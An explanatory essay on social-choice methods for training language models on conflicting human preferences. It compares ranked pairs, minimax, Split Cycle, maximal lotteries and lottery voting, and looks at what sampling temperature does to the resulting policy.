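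The method avoids the impossibility theorem by assuming that the policy can adjust each feature independently, for example by adding detail without making the answer longer. But in real answers, improving one feature often worsens another. The guarantee about average utility also includes an error term proportional to k/√n, so for 100 people the guarantee is weak unless each of them makes far more than 10,000 comparisons.

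The median also does not reflect how strongly people feel. In the earlier recipe example, 32 per cent of people want allergy advice and care about it five times as much as the majority who would rather leave it out. The average weight favours including the advice, but the median favours leaving it out.

Developers could instead pay people in a way that makes honesty worthwhile. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes proposals to adapt auction-style payments to language model training, as well as older methods that base people's rewards on how their answers relate to other people's. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications. Rewarding agreement is particularly risky when tastes differ. If two annotators earn a bonus for giving the same answer, someone with unusual preferences will earn more by guessing what the majority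 thinks than by telling the truth.

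## Breaking a cycle by chance or by a fixed rule

A developer can break a majority cycle without randomising. Some voting rules choose the Condorcet winner when there is one and otherwise disregard the narrowest majority in the cycle, as Condorcet advised. A chatbot trained this way could give everyone the same answer. But a majority would then prefer some other answer, whereas no policy beats a maximal lottery on average.

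### Disregarding the narrowest majority

Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Split Cycle*, compare several rules of this kind, including these three:

- Ranked pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, goes through the majorities from largest to smallest. It accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted.
- Minimax elects the response whose worst defeat is smallest.
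- Split Cycle, Holliday and Pacuit's own proposal, finds the smallest margin in every cycle and discards those majorities. Any response that is then undefeated wins.

In Brandt's cycle, a beats b by a margin of 1, c beats a by 2/3 and b beats c by 1/3. Ranked pairs accepts a over b, then c over a, and rejects b over c because it would complete the cycle, so its ranking is c, a, b. Minimax picks c, whose worst defeat is 1/3, compared with 2/3 for a and 1 for b. Split Cycle discards b's win over c, which leaves c undefeated.

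All three rules therefore elect c, but the maximal lottery gives c a probability of only one half. It divides the other half between a and b, although five-sixths of people prefer c to a and everyone prefers a to b. Holliday and Pacuit discuss a similar cycle and argue that "the fairest way to respond in this case is to elect c". But a rival chatbot that always gave b would beat one that always gave c by two to one.

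Ranked pairs produces a complete ranking, which a reward model can represent, so the developer can keep the usual training method. But all three rules need a list of responses and the margins between them, which a developer has for a few sampled responses but not for everything a model could write.

### What each rule gives up

Minimax, ranked pairs and Split Cycle agree on any cycle of three responses with unequal margins, but can disagree when there are more responses. Suppose nine people compare an answer D with three wordings of a different answer. Five people prefer every wording to D, and four prefer D to every wording. Their preferences among the wordings form a cycle in which each wording loses to another by six to three. Minimax elects D because it loses to each wording by only five to four. Ranked pairs and Split Cycle do not elect D, because they never elect a response that loses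 to all the others.

The table compares the three rules with the maximal lottery. Hurting a response means removing it from the winners or, for the lottery, lowering its probability.

| | Ranked pairs | Minimax | Split Cycle | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the Condorcet winner | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Never chooses a response that loses to all others | yes | no | yes | yes |
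| Exact copies of a response don't affect the others | yes, with a suitable tie-break | no | yes | yes |
| Moving a response up in a ranking never hurts it | yes | yes | yes | no |
| New people who rank a response first never hurt it | no | yes | yes | no |
| If two groups choose the same result, so does the combined group | no | no | no | yes |

Split Cycle does well on these tests partly because it sometimes leaves several winners, even when no two margins are equal. In Holliday and Pacuit's simulations of very large electorates, it left an average of 1.01 winners with four options, 1.16 with ten and 1.62 with thirty. They accept "a slightly greater role for chance" in choosing among those winners to get the rule's other properties.

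The lottery's failure in the fourth row is limited because, as Brandt notes, x's probability cannot fall relative to y's when more people come to prefer x to y. When ten people moved A above B in an earlier example, the probabilities of A and B both fell from 25 to 20 per cent.

Maximal lotteries also give people a reason to take part. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that if a rule always picks a single winner and chooses Condorcet winners, some people can sometimes get a better result by not voting. According to Brandt, maximal lotteries are the only rule that chooses Condorcet winners and meets a strong version of the requirement that voting should never give the voter a worse result. Holliday and Pacuit are not troubled by Moulin's result. They think a rule goes wrong when a response loses because somebody new ranks it first, which can happen under a maximal lottery but not under Split Cycle.

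### Even cycles and near-ties

In the even cycle of Ana, Bob and Carla, all three majorities are equally narrow. Split Cycle discards them all and leaves every response undefeated. Under minimax, the three responses tie because their worst defeats are equal. Ranked pairs can produce any of three rankings, depending on which majority it processes last.

The developer then needs a tie-break. Holliday and Pacuit suggest a random choice or a runoff in which new voters may take part. New voters will usually break the tie, but if the population itself is evenly divided, the result depends on who happens to vote. Alphabetical order would arbitrarily favour one response, and using one person's ranking would favour that person. A fixed rule therefore still relies on chance or favouritism when the argument for a lottery is strongest.

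When the majorities in a cycle are nearly equal, a small change in people's rankings can change a fixed rule's choice. Suppose 101 people share Ana's ranking, 100 share Bob's and 99 share Carla's. C's win over A is the narrowest, so the three rules choose A. If two people switch from Ana's ranking to Carla's, A's win over B becomes the narrowest and the rules choose B. The maximal lottery gives each response a probability of about a third in both cases, and no probability changes by more than 1.4 percentage points.

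The lottery is less stable when one majority is close to a tie. In the earlier population of 45 per cent like Ana, 35 per cent like Bob and 20 per cent like Carla, a small error in measuring C's narrow win over A can raise A's probability from 30 to 100 per cent. The fixed rules choose A either way, because they disregard that narrow win. A developer with noisy data therefore has some reason to prefer a fixed rule when one majority is clearly the narrowest, and the lottery when all three are about equal.

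### Equal claims and lottery voting

The main moral argument for chance is that people with equal claims deserve equal chances. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, draws on the philosopher John Broome's argument that fairness requires satisfying competing claims in proportion to their strength. If the outcome can't be divided that way, proportional chances may be the best substitute. Saunders also cites Peter Stone's 2007 defence of the justice of lotteries. Ana, Bob and Carla have equal claims and want incompatible things, so on this view each should have a one-third chance of getting their favourite.

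Saunders applies the idea to lottery voting, which is another name for random dictatorship. In one example, three-quarters of a society care mainly about economic efficiency and a quarter care mainly about beauty and the environment. If they vote on four questions that divide them this way, majority rule gives the larger group all four. Tossing a coin each time would give each group two on average, which is too many for the smaller group. Lottery voting gives the smaller group one on average.

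*Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting* (Amar, 1984) had earlier proposed lottery voting for electing legislators, as a thought experiment. Each district would draw one ballot at random to pick its representative, so over many districts a party's share of seats would come close to its share of votes. Amar argued that this would help groups such as libertarians and socialists, who had been denied fair representation, without requiring judges to decide which minorities deserve special protection. Lottery voting would similarly spare a developer from sorting annotators into groups.

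These arguments support lottery voting much better than maximal lotteries. Both methods give the same probabilities in an even cycle, but in an uneven one the maximal lottery's probabilities aren't proportional to the sizes of the groups, which is unfair if fairness means proportional chances. The case for those probabilities has to rest on the fact that no other policy beats them.

The best-known complaint about lottery voting is Allan Gibbard's, that it "leaves too much to chance". In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) lists lottery voting among three "unattractive" ways to stop people from gaining by misreporting their preferences, and calls schemes of this type "grossly defective" for community decisions. But Barbera (1977), in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, proved that any rule that respects unanimity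 and limits the role of chance is either dictatorial or open to manipulation by misreporting.

Gibbard's complaint is most serious when almost everyone agrees. If 99 per cent of people favour one answer, lottery voting gives about 10,000 of every million users the other one. For a single decision, there is a one per cent chance that the whole community gets an answer that 99 per cent of its members oppose. The complaint is much weaker against a maximal lottery, which randomises only when no answer beats all the others.

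Saunders accepts that lottery voting needs safeguards. Courts could strike down unjust options before the draw, and an option could need the support of at least 10 per cent of voters to enter it. A developer could likewise remove dangerous responses first. Saunders also limits the argument to conflicts of interest in which a lasting minority would otherwise always lose. If majorities change from one question to the next, majority rule will usually satisfy more people.

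### The same question a million times

Suppose a million people, split 45, 35 and 20 per cent as before, ask a chatbot whether to leave a steady job for a start-up. If the chatbot draws every answer from the maximal lottery, the share of people who receive each answer will be close to its probability, and the number who receive A will almost certainly be within 2,000 of 300,000. The table compares this with lottery voting and with always giving A, which all three fixed rules select.

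| Policy | Users who get their first choice | Users who get their last choice | Group most likely to get its last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 450,000 | 200,000 | people like Carla, 100% |
| Maximal lottery | 365,000 | 365,000 | people like Ana, 60% |
| Lottery voting | 365,000 | 317,500 | people like Carla, 45% |

Always giving A produces more first choices and fewer last choices than either lottery, but everyone like Carla gets their last choice every time. Lottery voting spreads the bad results more evenly. The maximal lottery is a poor compromise here because it produces the most last choices and gives most of them to the largest group.

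If the chatbot always gives A in an even cycle, a third of users get their first choice, a third get their second, and a third, those like Carla, get their last. A lottery is fairer because it gives all three types of user the same mix of results, but it does not change how many users get their first, second or last choice.

Randomising also means that people who ask the same question can receive different advice. Under the maximal lottery, two users have a 54 per cent chance of getting different answers. This does little harm for a question of taste, but on a political question each user might hear one view without learning that others received another, even though the million answers would be balanced overall. An answer that presents several views would avoid this, if people like it enough for it to win.

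The comparison with elections is also weaker when a chatbot advises people separately. Everyone lives with the result of an election, so a minority benefits whenever the draw picks one of its ballots. A chatbot's lottery gives each opinion a share of the answers but ignores who is asking, so B is as likely to go to someone like Ana as to someone like Carla. When the answer affects only the user, personalisation is better at giving people answers that match their own opinions.

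A developer could draw an answer once for each user and keep it, so that nobody gets contradictory advice by asking twice. The chatbot could also give the answers in rotation, so that each gets exactly its intended share. Saunders rejects taking turns in politics because groups change and would manipulate the agenda so that their turns fell on the important questions. Neither problem is serious when a chatbot keeps receiving the same question.

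### A decision that happens once

Now suppose a town with the same mix of preferences lets an AI system choose one of three plans for a historic site, and nobody can undo the result. Only one plan can be carried out, so there are no shares to divide. The fixed rules choose plan A, though 55 per cent of residents prefer C to A. The maximal lottery has a 60 per cent chance of choosing C, though 65 per cent prefer B to C, and a 10 per cent chance of choosing B, though 80 per cent prefer A to B.

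The guarantee that no policy beats the lottery applies only before the draw. Afterwards the town has a single plan, and a majority prefers another one. That majority can be larger in longer cycles. Suppose ten people rank ten plans in the same circular order, each starting from a different plan. Whichever plan the lottery draws, nine of the ten people prefer the plan just before it in that order. A fixed rule has the same problem, so in this case chance makes the procedure fairer but doesn't make the result easier to accept.

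Saunders acknowledges that a fair procedure can have an unfair result. In the society described earlier, the smaller group has a 32 per cent chance of losing all four lottery votes. Saunders replies that its members still have a real chance of winning the next vote, unlike a permanent minority under majority rule. That is a reasonable answer for a series of votes, but not for a one-off decision.

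Philosophers have argued about a harder version of this problem. Forced to choose between saving one person and saving five others, John Taurek would toss a coin, which gives everyone a 50 per cent chance of survival. T. M. Scanlon would save the five, because a coin toss gives no weight to the extra people. Others would hold a weighted lottery, which gives the single person a one in six chance. Saunders finds weighted lotteries more reasonable for votes than for rescues, because in a vote neither option has to be worse than the other, and people often want their opinion to count as well as to get their way.

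Whether to draw lots therefore depends on the stakes and the kind of disagreement. If the residents disagree about which plan is structurally safe, some of them are mistaken, and a draw ignores evidence about who is right. Condorcet's reasoning suggests trusting the larger majorities instead. If they disagree only about what they like, and the groups are about equal, a public draw is easier to defend than a tie-break that the developer chose in private. But when a decision is irreversible, there is also good reason to wait, consult more people or look for a fourth plan before drawing lots.

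### Deploying only the most likely answer

A developer can train a policy towards a lottery and then remove the randomness when people use it by changing the temperature, a setting that controls how much a language model's answers vary. At temperature one, the model samples from the probabilities it learned, and at zero it always picks the most likely next word. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that the original argument for NLHF was partly that its equilibrium can be more diverse than the result of reward-based training. Setting the temperature to zero removes that diversity.

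If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always gives it, so removing the randomness makes no difference. In a cycle of three, where each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, the most likely response is the one that takes no part in the largest majority. It may not be the one that a fixed rule would choose:

| Cycle | Fixed rules | Most likely under the maximal lottery | Worst defeat of the most likely response |
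|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt's margins of 1, 1/3 and 2/3 | c | c, 50% | 67 to 33 |
| 45, 35 and 20 per cent | A | C, 60% | 65 to 35 |
| 49.9, 25.1 and 25 per cent | A | C, 50% | 75 to 25 |

In Brandt's cycle, the deployed model always gives c, as the fixed rules recommend. In the second cycle it always gives C, so 450,000 of the million users get their last choice, compared with 200,000 if it always gave A. The result is even worse in the last row, where the model always gives C because C is slightly more likely than A under the lottery. Three-quarters of people prefer B to C, while A's only defeat is by 50.1 to 49.9.

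The theory therefore gives little support for deploying a model that returns only its most likely response. Holliday and colleagues treat NLHF as a rule that assigns a probability to every response, and the results about maximal lotteries also concern the whole distribution. The most likely response has neither the lottery's guarantee against rivals nor minimax's guarantee that its worst defeat is as small as possible.

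Lowering the temperature partway has a similar effect. If a temperature of one half applied to whole answers, it would square their probabilities and rescale them to sum to one. In the second cycle, C's probability would rise from 60 to 78 per cent, and a rival that always gave B would beat the model by 56 to 44.

Copies can also change which response is most likely. If the model divides C's 60 per cent equally among four wordings, each has 15 per cent, and A becomes the most likely response with 30 per cent. Copies don't change C's total share under the maximal lottery, but a developer who looks only at the most likely wording will still get A. In an even cycle, if A and B begin with the same word and C begins with another, a model that chooses one word at a time at temperature zero will start with the shared word and never give C.

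If a model is trained to give each response a probability in proportion to its first choices, removing the randomness from sampling defeats the purpose. With two responses, a 51 to 49 split becomes 100 to 0. With more than two, the model always gives the response with the most first choices, even if most people would prefer one particular alternative to it, as in Maskin's example of vote splitting. A developer who wants a single answer would do better to apply a fixed rule directly to the margins, and one who wants a lottery has to keep the temperature at one.
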